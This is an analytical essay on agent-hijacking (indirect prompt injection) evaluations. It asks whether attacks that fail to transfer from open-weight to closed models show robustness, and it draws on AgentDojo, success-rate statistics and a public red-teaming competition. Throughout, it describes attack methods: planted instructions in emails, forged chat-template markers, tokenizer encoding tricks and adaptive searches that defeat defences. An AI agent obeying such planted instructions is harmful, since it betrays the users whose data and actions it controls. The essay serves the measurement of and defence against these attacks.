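# Does the failure of hijacking attacks to transfer show that a model is robust, or only that it is different?

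## What agent hijacking is and how a transfer test works

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries it out as though its user had asked. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that a hijacked agent might, for example, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger or download and run a malicious program.

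Researchers develop many of these attacks on models whose weights anyone can download. They then try the attacks on the closed commercial models that most people use, where many fail. The failure could mean that the closed model resists hijacking, or only that the attack was fitted to a different model. To tell which, readers need to know what the researchers counted and how hard the attacker tried.

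### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, formats its input and runs the actions it chooses. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives a system message describing its role and tools, followed by the user's task. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool, such as one that lists unread emails, and gets the result back as text. It repeats these steps until it finishes the task.

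The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A chat template joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool's output, with special markers between them. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers separate a tool's output from an instruction, since nothing in the architecture does. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the markers as a ranking of authority, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model should use a tool's output as information but never obey it. Training can encourage a model to respect that ranking, but nothing guarantees that it will.

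Older software had a similar problem, which engineers fixed. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database treat the input as data, whatever it contains. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in notion of "data". In the post's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. If the argument is right, resistance to hijacking is a matter of degree, and researchers have to measure it as a rate.

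### An email assistant and a missed deadline

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a large public hijacking competition, gives this scenario. A user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages, and the assistant fetches the inbox through a tool. One message is a fake marketing email, part of which the attacker controls. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a different message, about a critical contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a harmless-looking list of emails, misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect anything.

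A program checked whether the agent made the harmful tool call. A language model then scored the answer shown to the user on criteria that always included whether it concealed the attack. In 32 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks, so an agent that made the harmful call but told the user about the strange instruction counted as not hijacked. This is a stricter standard for a successful attack than most tests use.

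In another respect, the rules favored the attacker, who could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew the exact tool call to aim for, which a real attacker would have to guess or find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems fair given what the attacker knew, but a more skilled or more patient attacker might do better with the same information.

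The user in this scenario is the victim, whereas in jailbreaking the user is the attacker, who writes prompts to get forbidden content out of the model. People often confuse the two, and Willison (2024) wrote a blog post complaining about it. The terms do overlap in some cases. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more authoritative role, such as the system prompt.

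A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces certain text, but a hijacking succeeds only when the agent calls the right tools with the right arguments, sometimes over many steps, so a test has to check those calls. The action may also be harmless in itself. An assistant should mark an email as read if its user asks, for example, so a model has to keep track of where a request came from and cannot protect itself by refusing forbidden topics.

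### AgentDojo

Several of the studies on transfer use the same test environment, *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich. It simulates four workplaces, each with a state and tools that read or change that state. In the office workspace, for example, the state is an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of dummy data. A user task is an ordinary request, and an injection task is an attacker's goal. The test cases are all the possible pairs of a user task and an injection task from the same workplace.

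| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible to the attacker |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

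The attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After each run, a fixed function checks the state of the environment to see, for example, whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues used a function instead of a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

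AgentDojo also records how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. This helps rule out a third explanation for a low attack success rate, that the agent is simply incompetent. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Hofer and colleagues suspect something similar of Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that resisted more attacks than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

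CAISI ran its hijacking experiments on AgentDojo, and the UK AI Security Institute includes it in Inspect Evals, its collection of tests. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports results for 13 models from six providers on all four workplaces. These studies do not all run the same cases, so two success rates "on AgentDojo" can refer to rather different sets. Hofer and colleagues put the current total at over 900 cases and selected 80 for their own experiments. Some of the growth probably comes from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version whose added tasks on mass data theft are now part of the original.

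### What a success rate counts

The formula is simple:

attack success rate = successes ÷ number of attempts or test cases counted

The problem is the denominator of the success rate. For example, a hypothetical test might have 10 cases with 10 attempts at each, or 100 attempts in all. Six attempts succeed in the first case, one each in the second and third, and none in the other seven.

- Per attempt, the rate is 8 out of 100, or 8%.
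- Per test case, with only the first try counted, it might be 1 out of 10, or 10%, if the first case fell at once and the others did not.
- As at least one success in 10 tries, it is 3 out of 10, or 30%.

Even when the model and the attack stay the same, a reader cannot convert the success rate for one try into the rate for several tries without the results for each case. If a single try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Using the average of 8% for p and setting N = 10 gives 57%, almost double the true 30%, because the successes cluster in one easy case.

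In real tests, too, successful attacks cluster in certain cases. CAISI attacked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five injection tasks, and the average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25 tries. If every case had had the same 57% chance of success on each try, 25 tries would have succeeded in practically all of them. Evidently the attacks hardly ever worked on a fifth of the cases.

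With stronger models, the measures can differ so widely that the same results could be used to call a model safe or unsafe. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but they covered 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Hofer and colleagues report that their best attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of runs, but it succeeded at least once in 30% of test cases when the attacker made four independent attempts at developing an injection.

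Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in published work on jailbreaking. One study reported that its method beat a rival by 89% to 31%. For the 89% figure, a prompt in effect counted as broken if any of 392 sampled responses was harmful, while the 31% figure was based on one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

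### Access, budget and robustness

Outsiders can download and inspect the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but they can use a closed model only through its maker's service. This largely determines what an attacker can do. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. An open-weight model permits both kinds of attack, while a closed model normally gives outsiders black-box access at most.

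Hofer and colleagues compare a white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), with a black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). GCG uses gradients to guide swaps of individual tokens in the injection, making a chosen response more likely. TAP uses a second language model to write candidate injections and refine the most promising ones based on how the agent reacts. An attacker who knows the victim's exact task can tailor the injection to it, while one who does not must find an injection that works across many tasks.

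Then there is the attacker's budget, which covers queries, computing time, money, human hours and repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate supports comparisons only when the researchers have specified these conditions, along with the attacker's goals and the criterion of success. The same holds for robustness, which here means how seldom the best attack available to an attacker of stated access and budget succeeds. In symbols, let A be the set of attacks that such an attacker could find, and ASR(a, M) the success rate of attack a on model M. The vulnerability of M to this attacker is then

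V(M) = the maximum of ASR(a, M) over all attacks a in A

and M is robust to the extent that V(M) is small. More access or a larger budget enlarges A, so V(M) can only stay the same or rise. A model can be robust against an outsider with a hundred queries and fragile against someone who holds its weights.

Nobody can try every attack in A. Each attack researchers try gives a lower bound on V(M), and the real maximum may be much higher. Debenedetti and colleagues get somewhat closer to the best attacker by running several attacks and counting a test case as broken if any of them succeeds. They also warn against relying on a static attack set, a fixed list replayed on every model, because developers can easily build a weak defence that happens to stop those attacks.

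### The steps of a transfer test

In a direct attack, the attacker develops the attack on the model that is its target. In a transfer attack the two models differ. A transfer test runs as follows:

1. Develop attacks on the source model, with whatever access it allows.
2. Keep the attacks that succeeded there.
3. Replay them on the target model, with no change to the text and no further search.
4. Count the successes and divide by the number of replays.

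Hofer and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, as their source model. GCG placed 15 optimised tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it. The researchers then picked 20 test cases in which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time, and replayed the injections on seven other models. They ran each injection six times because an agent may respond differently to the same input.

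That variation also affects step 2, because an attack that succeeded once on the source may fail there the next time. The share of past successes that work again on the same model is called the replay rate. In this experiment, the selected attacks tailored to a single task succeeded in 61.3% of runs on Qwen3-4B, the source. Even an identical target would have scored roughly that, so it makes sense to compare a target's score with about 61% rather than 100%.

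The rate was under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This low rate is consistent with two explanations. These models may be robust, meaning they would also defeat most attacks developed directly against them with a similar budget. Or they may merely be different from Qwen3-4B, in which case the injections exploited peculiarities of that model, and equal effort spent on the target models would find other injections that work.

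The experiments by Hofer and colleagues give some support to both explanations. GPT-5 tended to ignore blunt commands to drop the user's task, and it often asked a clarifying question when the attack needed it to act at once. These habits should weaken many kinds of attack, including ones nobody has written yet, which favours robustness. However, the same GCG injections still succeeded in 24% to 30% of runs on Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family as the source, Qwen3-4B, with nearly sixty times as many parameters. Size alone did not stop them, and Hofer and colleagues attribute the failures on other models mainly to differences in architecture and training. When they ran TAP directly on GPT-5, the successful injections instead presented the harmful step as normal document content, or as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. A search on Qwen3-4B was unlikely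 to find such attacks, because blunt commands often worked there on the first attempt.

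## The argument from failed transfer to robustness, premise by premise

When injections developed on Qwen3-4B succeed in under 2% of runs on GPT-5, it is tempting to conclude that GPT-5 resists hijacking. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The attacks reliably work on the source model.
2. Each attack got a fair run on the target model.
3. Nobody chose the attacks by how they did on the target.
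4. The attacks represent what someone attacking the target would use.

If all four premises hold, the target probably resists such attackers. A low success rate does not establish any of them, and each one fails in some real cases.

### Attacks that work on the source

An attack that rarely works on its own source model will fail on most other models too, whatever they are like. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks from their competition and reran them on the models they had originally broken, and many failed.

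Even an attack's success rate on its source model is a poor guide to how well it transfers. The "universal" injections that Hofer and colleagues optimised over many tasks at once succeeded in 47.5% of runs on Qwen3-4B, less often than the ones tailored to a single task. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the universal injections succeeded more often, in 7.7% of runs compared with 1.9% for the tailored ones. Perhaps the search had fitted the tailored injections too closely to one model and one situation.

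### A fair run on the target

Some agents are too weak to do what the attacker wants, which the published version of *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) calls "security by incompetence". *WASP* is a benchmark that tests web-browsing agents with instructions planted in posts and comments on copies of GitLab and Reddit. It records separately whether an agent drops the user's task for the attacker's and whether it finishes the attacker's task. An agent running on OpenAI's o1 started on the attacker's task in 85.7% of cases and finished it in 16.7%. One running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 started in 50.0% and finished in 3.6%.

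Someone who saw only the 3.6% might mistake it for resistance. These agents date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably finish more of what they start, so the problem now mostly concerns small models and long, complicated attacks. It can be checked for, because AgentDojo, as Hofer and colleagues mention, can give the agent the attacker's goal as though it were the user's own request. If the agent cannot do it even then, its failure under attack is no evidence of robustness.

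An attack may fail even on a capable target because it is worded for a different model. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested a GPT-4 model with an injection that addressed it as "the model", the attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases. When the injection called it "Claude", the rate fell to 23.7%. A transfer test that replays an attack written for Claude word for word can therefore make GPT-4 look more robust just because the attack uses the wrong name.

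The chat template can have a much larger effect. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) wrapped injections in forged copies of the markers that separate system, user and tool messages. On AgentDojo, plain-text injections succeeded in 0.3% of cases against GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, while injections wrapped in that model's own markers succeeded in 51.4%. When one model's markers were used on another model, success rose with the similarity between the two templates. An attack in the source model's format can therefore fail on a target model that would have followed the same instruction in its own format.

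Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* by comparing a model with itself. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can pass a forged marker to the model as one reserved token or as several ordinary word fragments, without changing the weights or the visible text. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the ordinary encoding reduced attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on InjecAgent, another hijacking benchmark. On Qwen3-8B the reduction was only 8 points, because that model could still recognise the forged message from its text. The comparison controlled for the extra tokens created by splitting a marker.

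It is hard to say whether this counts as robustness or difference. Operators can choose the ordinary encoding as a defence, and it stops most of these attacks on three of the four models, but it does not make the models any better at telling data from instructions. On Llama-3.1, substituting the vector of the nearest ordinary token restored the attack, and an attacker who searched for such substitutes found them on three of the four model families. The defence therefore works well against an attacker who replays the old markers, but less well against one who looks for new ones.

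The harness can also affect whether an attack transfers. According to *Harness Matters* (2026), findings about the security of web agents are often tied to specific agents. For instance, if a harness strips comments from web pages, attacks hidden in comments will fail, but they may still hijack the same model in another harness.

### Choosing attacks by their results

Suppose 1,000 attacks work on a source model and 100 of them also work on the target. If the researchers withhold those 100 and publish the rest, anyone who tests the published set on the target will measure a success rate of about zero, although the true rate was 10%. Researchers can have good reasons to select attacks this way. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released had all broken a Qwen model and failed on every closed model, which made them safer to publish. Their failure on those closed models is therefore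 a result of how they were selected.

The same bias can also arise when a developer trains a model on well-known attacks and researchers then test it on similar ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks against it was 2%. The researchers raised the rate to 96% by searching for attacks that worked on that specific model.

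### What an attacker would use

Someone who wants to hijack a particular agent will drop the attacks that fail on it and improve the ones that nearly work. Transferred attacks haven't been selected or improved against that agent. Nasr and colleagues found gaps between static and adaptive attacks as large as the one for Meta SecAlign when they tested two prompting defences, one that marks off the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

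The gap is sometimes smaller. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a filter called PIGuard. The static attack succeeded 0.0% of the time and the generated ones 8.2%, rising to 13.2% in the banking environment. The static result understated the agent's vulnerability, but an agent that stops over 90% of attacks aimed at it is still fairly resistant. Some of that resistance came from the filter, which also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

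The success rate of transferred attacks depends a great deal on how they were developed. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) concerns direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model directly rather than through a document or email. Attacks developed with a version of GCG succeeded 58.6% of the time on their source model and 5.55% of the time after transfer to Llama 3.1. For the paper's own method, the rates were 71.6% and 44.4%. A tester who had only the GCG attacks would have thought Llama 3.1 about eight times as resistant as a tester who had only the paper's attacks would have.

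### The best transferred attack is a lower bound

A model's vulnerability V(M) is the success rate of the best attack in A, the set of attacks open to a given attacker. Let T be the set of transferred attacks. If the attacker can download the source model and afford to search on it, T is a subset of A. It follows that

average of ASR(a, M) over T ≤ maximum of ASR(a, M) over T ≤ V(M)

The first inequality matters because transfer studies usually report the average, while an attacker can pick the best attack. The second holds because T is only part of A. One attack that works reliably is enough to prove that the model has a weakness, but however many attacks in T fail, another attack in A may still work every time.

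Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out the same idea for image classifiers, where an attacker changes pixels slightly to cause a wrong label. They compare the loss under the worst possible change with the loss under the changes that a particular attack method finds. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that method:

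obscurity = true worst-case loss − measured loss

A model can score well in a test because it has few weaknesses or because its weaknesses are hard to find. In one case, Uesato and colleagues tested a classifier with a filter that cleaned up images. It kept 75% accuracy against attacks transferred from the unfiltered version, but accuracy fell to 0% when they attacked the classifier and filter together.

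Stronger attacks do not always lower measured accuracy, though. A different classifier, trained on attacks that its developers regenerated throughout training, had 47% accuracy under the standard attack and 51% under the alternative one. This makes it more likely that the standard attack had found most of the classifier's weaknesses, although, as Nasr and colleagues put it, "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust".

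GPT-5 falls somewhere between these cases. When Hofer and colleagues searched for injections directly against GPT-5, the success rate per run was only a few percentage points higher than for the transferred injections, but the new injections still broke 30% of the test cases at least once.

### How much a failure should change a reader's mind

Failures can still be evidence, even though they are not proof. How strong they are depends on how often the attack would have failed anyway. Suppose a reader gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the target is robust and that it is merely different from the source. By Bayes' rule, after a failed attack

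new odds = old odds × P(failure if robust) ÷ P(failure if merely different)

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Kind of attack | Robust model stops it | Merely different model stops it | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "robust" after 1 failure | After 20 independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely carries over | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 52% | 85% |
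| Often carries over | 98% | 40% | 2.45 | 71% | over 99.9% |

If an attack rarely transfers to other models, one failure raises a reader's confidence that the model is robust from 50% to only 52%, which is hardly worth reporting. If the attack often transfers, one failure raises that confidence to 71%.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. In the first row, an attack succeeds against a robust model 2% of the time and against a merely different one 10% of the time, so one success divides the odds that the model is robust by five. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is robust would be almost exactly back at 50% after nineteen independent failures and one success.

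Real transfer tests can be even less informative than the first row. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped the tailored GCG injections in about 98% of runs, as the robust model in the table would. But *AutoDojo*'s injections hijacked the same model, with no added defence, in 13.9% of banking cases where the user had fully specified the task. Where the user had left more to the agent, the rate was as high as 66.7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test cases, but it suggests that a model can stop nearly all transferred GCG injections without being robust. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

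Testers can get better evidence by using injections that worked on a model that is harder to hijack. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that, on average, 82.5% of the tasks hijacked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, were also hijacked on each other model. For DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%. If those averages show how merely different models behave, and injections fail on a robust model at the invented rate of 98%, then the failure of an injection that had worked on GPT-5 would raise the reader's confidence that the new model is robust from 50% to about 85%. The failure of one that had worked on DeepSeek-R1 would raise it to about 62%. The first assumption is questionable, because some of the other models may have been fairly robust themselves.

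### Twenty failures with one cause

The last column of the table raises the likelihood ratio to the twentieth power, which is correct only if the failures are independent given each hypothesis. If all twenty injections use the source's chat markers and the target ignores those markers, they all fail for the same reason. The later failures then add almost no evidence to the first, and the reader's credence should stay near 52%.

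Attack collections contain many such families. Dziemian and colleagues found a cluster of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, who told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. A model that has learned to recognize this trick might stop all 63. Their transfer test set also contained up to nine attacks for each pair of source model and scenario, and attacks on the same scenario share a goal, a user task and a tool. Repeated runs of one injection are even more closely related.

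Statisticians often approximate the effect with an effective sample size. If n results come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, then

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Twenty results in a single group carry about as much information as two independent results if r = 0.5, and only as much as one if r = 1. Researchers seldom know r, but they can at least count scenarios, authors and attack templates as well as attempts.

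### Zero successes in n tries

When no attack succeeds, people often quote an upper bound of 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact version for medical trials in which none of n patients suffers a side effect. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

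(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the upper bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. The bound is 14% after 20 failures and 1% after 300.

Dziemian and colleagues took 276 attacks from the hijacking competition that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, replayed them against Claude Opus 4.5, and report a success rate of 0%. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.1% on the true rate. If the reported 0% was rounded down from one success, the bound is about 1.7%. But the 276 attacks cover at most 41 scenarios. If attacks on the same scenario all succeed or all fail, n is at most 41 and the bound is at least about 7%.

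Selection can invalidate the bound, just as dependence can. If someone has already removed the attacks that worked on the target, the formula is meaningless, no matter how large n is.

Even a valid bound covers only the average success rate of attacks like those in the sample, so it does not limit V(M). An average of 1% is compatible with 99 useless attacks and one that works every time, and a competent attacker would use that one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, pairs the 3/n rule with a question about how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. In a transfer test the attacks are the method of detection, so testing with weak attacks is like examining patients carelessly. Finding no successful attacks would be more convincing if the sample covered nearly all possible attacks. *Missing data as data* gives an example of such coverage, a city where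 99% of the population reports no burglaries, but nobody can try 99% of possible injections.

### The attacker who only copies

Some attackers will copy injections from papers and repositories and paste them unchanged into web pages or emails, and failed transfer is very good evidence that a model is robust against them. For such an attacker, the set A contains only published attacks, so a tester who runs all of them on the target measures V(M) itself, apart from chance variation, rather than a lower bound on it.

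This is worth measuring because copying an attack takes almost no skill. Someone who plants an instruction on a public page also often cannot know which model will read it, so adapting it to one target may not be worth the effort. Nasr and colleagues broke every defence they examined, but they still see practical value in filters that block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". It is unclear what share of real attackers fit that description.

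The test has to include the attacks that a sensible copier would choose, especially any already shown to work on the target. Some published attacks need no adaptation. For example, Chang and colleagues describe an injection that mixes the templates of several models, for use when the attacker does not know which model the agent uses. The test results also go out of date, because a copier can use a new attack as soon as someone publishes it. Copiers can also target many agents at once. At a success rate of 2% per run, an injection that 1,000 agents read would hijack about 20 of them.

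## What a public hijacking competition found about transfer

One way to learn what failed transfer means is to attack a model both directly and with attacks that worked on other models, then compare the results. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed allows this comparison for 13 models. People attacked each model directly, and the organisers then replayed a large sample of the successful attacks on all 13.

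### Three weeks of attacks on 13 models

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, ran the competition with advice from the US and British government AI institutes and several AI developers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), the company's announcement of the results, reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios involving tool-using assistants, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

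Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were roughly 60 successes in about 12,000 attempts on Opus, and roughly 1,700 in about 19,600 on Gemini. Gemini was hijacked at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating these rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly across models and strategies. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and GPT-5.1 was included only in the last wave. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters they had put around their models, so a commercial product might resist attacks better than the bare model. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates, because it stayed largely the same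 throughout the competition and the models hijacked most often had not attracted more attackers.

Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design and on the paper, and its models came out best. But participants did not see the models' names, and the same criteria for a successful attack applied to every model, so Anthropic's role probably did not change the ranking much.

### Replaying 2,679 successful attacks

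After the competition, the organisers removed duplicates and kept up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 competition models and on two added models, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 that does not reason before it answers. Four of the 15 models cannot process images, so the organisers left out the computer-use attacks for those four and tested them on the remaining 2,449.

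The results form a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target. Each cell contains

transfer rate from S to T = attacks from S that succeed on T ÷ attacks from S replayed on T

"Source" has a looser meaning here than in most transfer tests. It means the model that an attack broke during the competition, though the participant may have developed the attack elsewhere.

Averaging over all sources gives one replay result per target, which can stand next to the result of direct attack:

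| Model | Weights | Direct attack: successes per attempt | Replay: successes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | Under 8.5% | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | Under 8.5% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 8.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2, no reasoning | Open | Nobody attacked it | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | Nobody attacked it | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 0.5% | 2.5% |

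The replay rates are much higher because every replayed attack had already succeeded against at least one model, whereas the direct rates include all the clumsy and unfinished attempts. The rates can be compared between models within a column, but not between columns.

The replay column also includes attacks that came from the target itself. This matters for Opus, whose 2.5% success rate on 2,679 attacks is about 67 successes. Of those attacks, 44 came from Opus, and at least half of them worked on it again, so at least 22 of the 67 successes are not transfer. Excluding Opus's own attacks lowers the rate to about 1.7% at most. The correction makes less difference for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, because attacks from many other models also worked on it.

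### Closed models at both ends

Although Qwen attacks fail on Claude, closed models did not consistently resist transferred attacks better than open-weight models in the replay. 51% of the attacks worked on Nova 1 Premier, a closed Amazon model, almost the same share as on the open-weight Qwen3 VL, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also closed. Both closed models did worse than Kimi K2, which is open-weight.

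Open-weight models tended to be more vulnerable. Claude models resisted best, followed by xAI's Grok 4 and the GPT models, while the open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models did worse. Meta's SecAlign 70B was among the open-weight models that did worse, even though it was trained against injections. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Across the 13 models, the correlation between science score and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

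Closed models released since then differ just as widely, so whether a model is closed is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark that gives the attacker 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT 5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI.

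### Where the two rankings disagree

Models rank similarly overall under direct attack and under replay, which tests whether attacks transfer. Claude Opus 4.5 comes first in both by a wide margin, and the other Claude models and the GPT models also do well in both.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, was by far the most vulnerable of the 13 models under direct attack, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier both did worse in the replay. A tester with only the replay results would have picked the wrong model as the easiest to hijack.

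The mix of scenarios probably explains part of this. Gemini was weakest as a computer-use agent, where 16.2% of direct attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. But the full replay set had 2,679 attacks and models without vision faced 2,449 of them, so only 230, under 9%, were computer-use attacks. The replay therefore gave little weight to Gemini's worst weakness. Participants may also have found attacks that worked on Gemini but on few other models, which a replay of mostly attacks developed against other models would miss.

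Gemini 3 Pro was ranked only on replayed attacks, 16% of which succeeded. Dziemian calls this a major jump in robustness over Gemini 2.5 Pro. That may well be true, since the attacks came from 13 different models, including an older one from the same maker. But nobody in the competition searched for attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, while 344 of the replayed attacks had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the improvement could come from Gemini 3 Pro being different from the models that participants had spent three weeks learning to attack.

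### Attacks that fail the second time

The diagonal of the matrix gives the replay rate, which is how often a successful attack works again on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. Dziemian and colleagues note that this rate is similar to those of weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL.

About 60 of the 12,000 attempts against Opus succeeded, and 50% or more of the replays did. If the original successes had been flukes, with every attempt having the same 0.5% chance, only about 0.5% of the replays would have succeeded. So the participants had found real weaknesses in Opus that an attacker could use again, even though such weaknesses were rare.

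Many replays still failed. The model's answers may vary from run to run, and so may the verdicts of the language model that judges them. Some attacks also entered the collection after a single lucky success. A transfer rate of 50% may therefore be about as high as the attacks' own reliability allows.

Each attack was run only once, so the results for single attacks are much less reliable than the averages. If 40% of runs succeed in a cell with 300 attacks, the average is fairly precise. But an attack that works on a target half the time has an even chance of being recorded as a failure there. Dziemian and colleagues say that several runs per attack would have been better but were impractical given the size of the competition.

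### From strong models to weak ones

The matrix is very lopsided. Attacks that had broken Opus succeeded on every other model at least 44% of the time, while attacks from weak models almost never worked on Opus:

| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50%, as replays | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150) | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
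| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (454) | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276) | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". This slightly overstates the pattern, since more than a tenth of the attacks from Sonnet worked on the more robust Opus. But the pattern is strong, and there are two ways to explain it.

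The simpler explanation is that difficulty is nested. Suppose every attack has a strength, every model has a threshold, and an attack succeeds when its strength exceeds the model's threshold. An attack that beats a strong model then also beats every weaker one, but most attacks that beat a weak model fail against the strong one. Dziemian and colleagues lean toward this explanation, suggesting that attacks on well-trained models exploit basic flaws in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler tricks.

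Alternatively, models may have different weak points. An attack would then work well on the model it was developed on and perhaps on close relatives, but only by luck on other models. If difficulty is nested, an attack from Qwen3 VL fails on Opus because Opus is harder to hijack, but with different weak points it may fail because Opus has other weaknesses that nobody would find by studying Qwen3 VL.

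### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic

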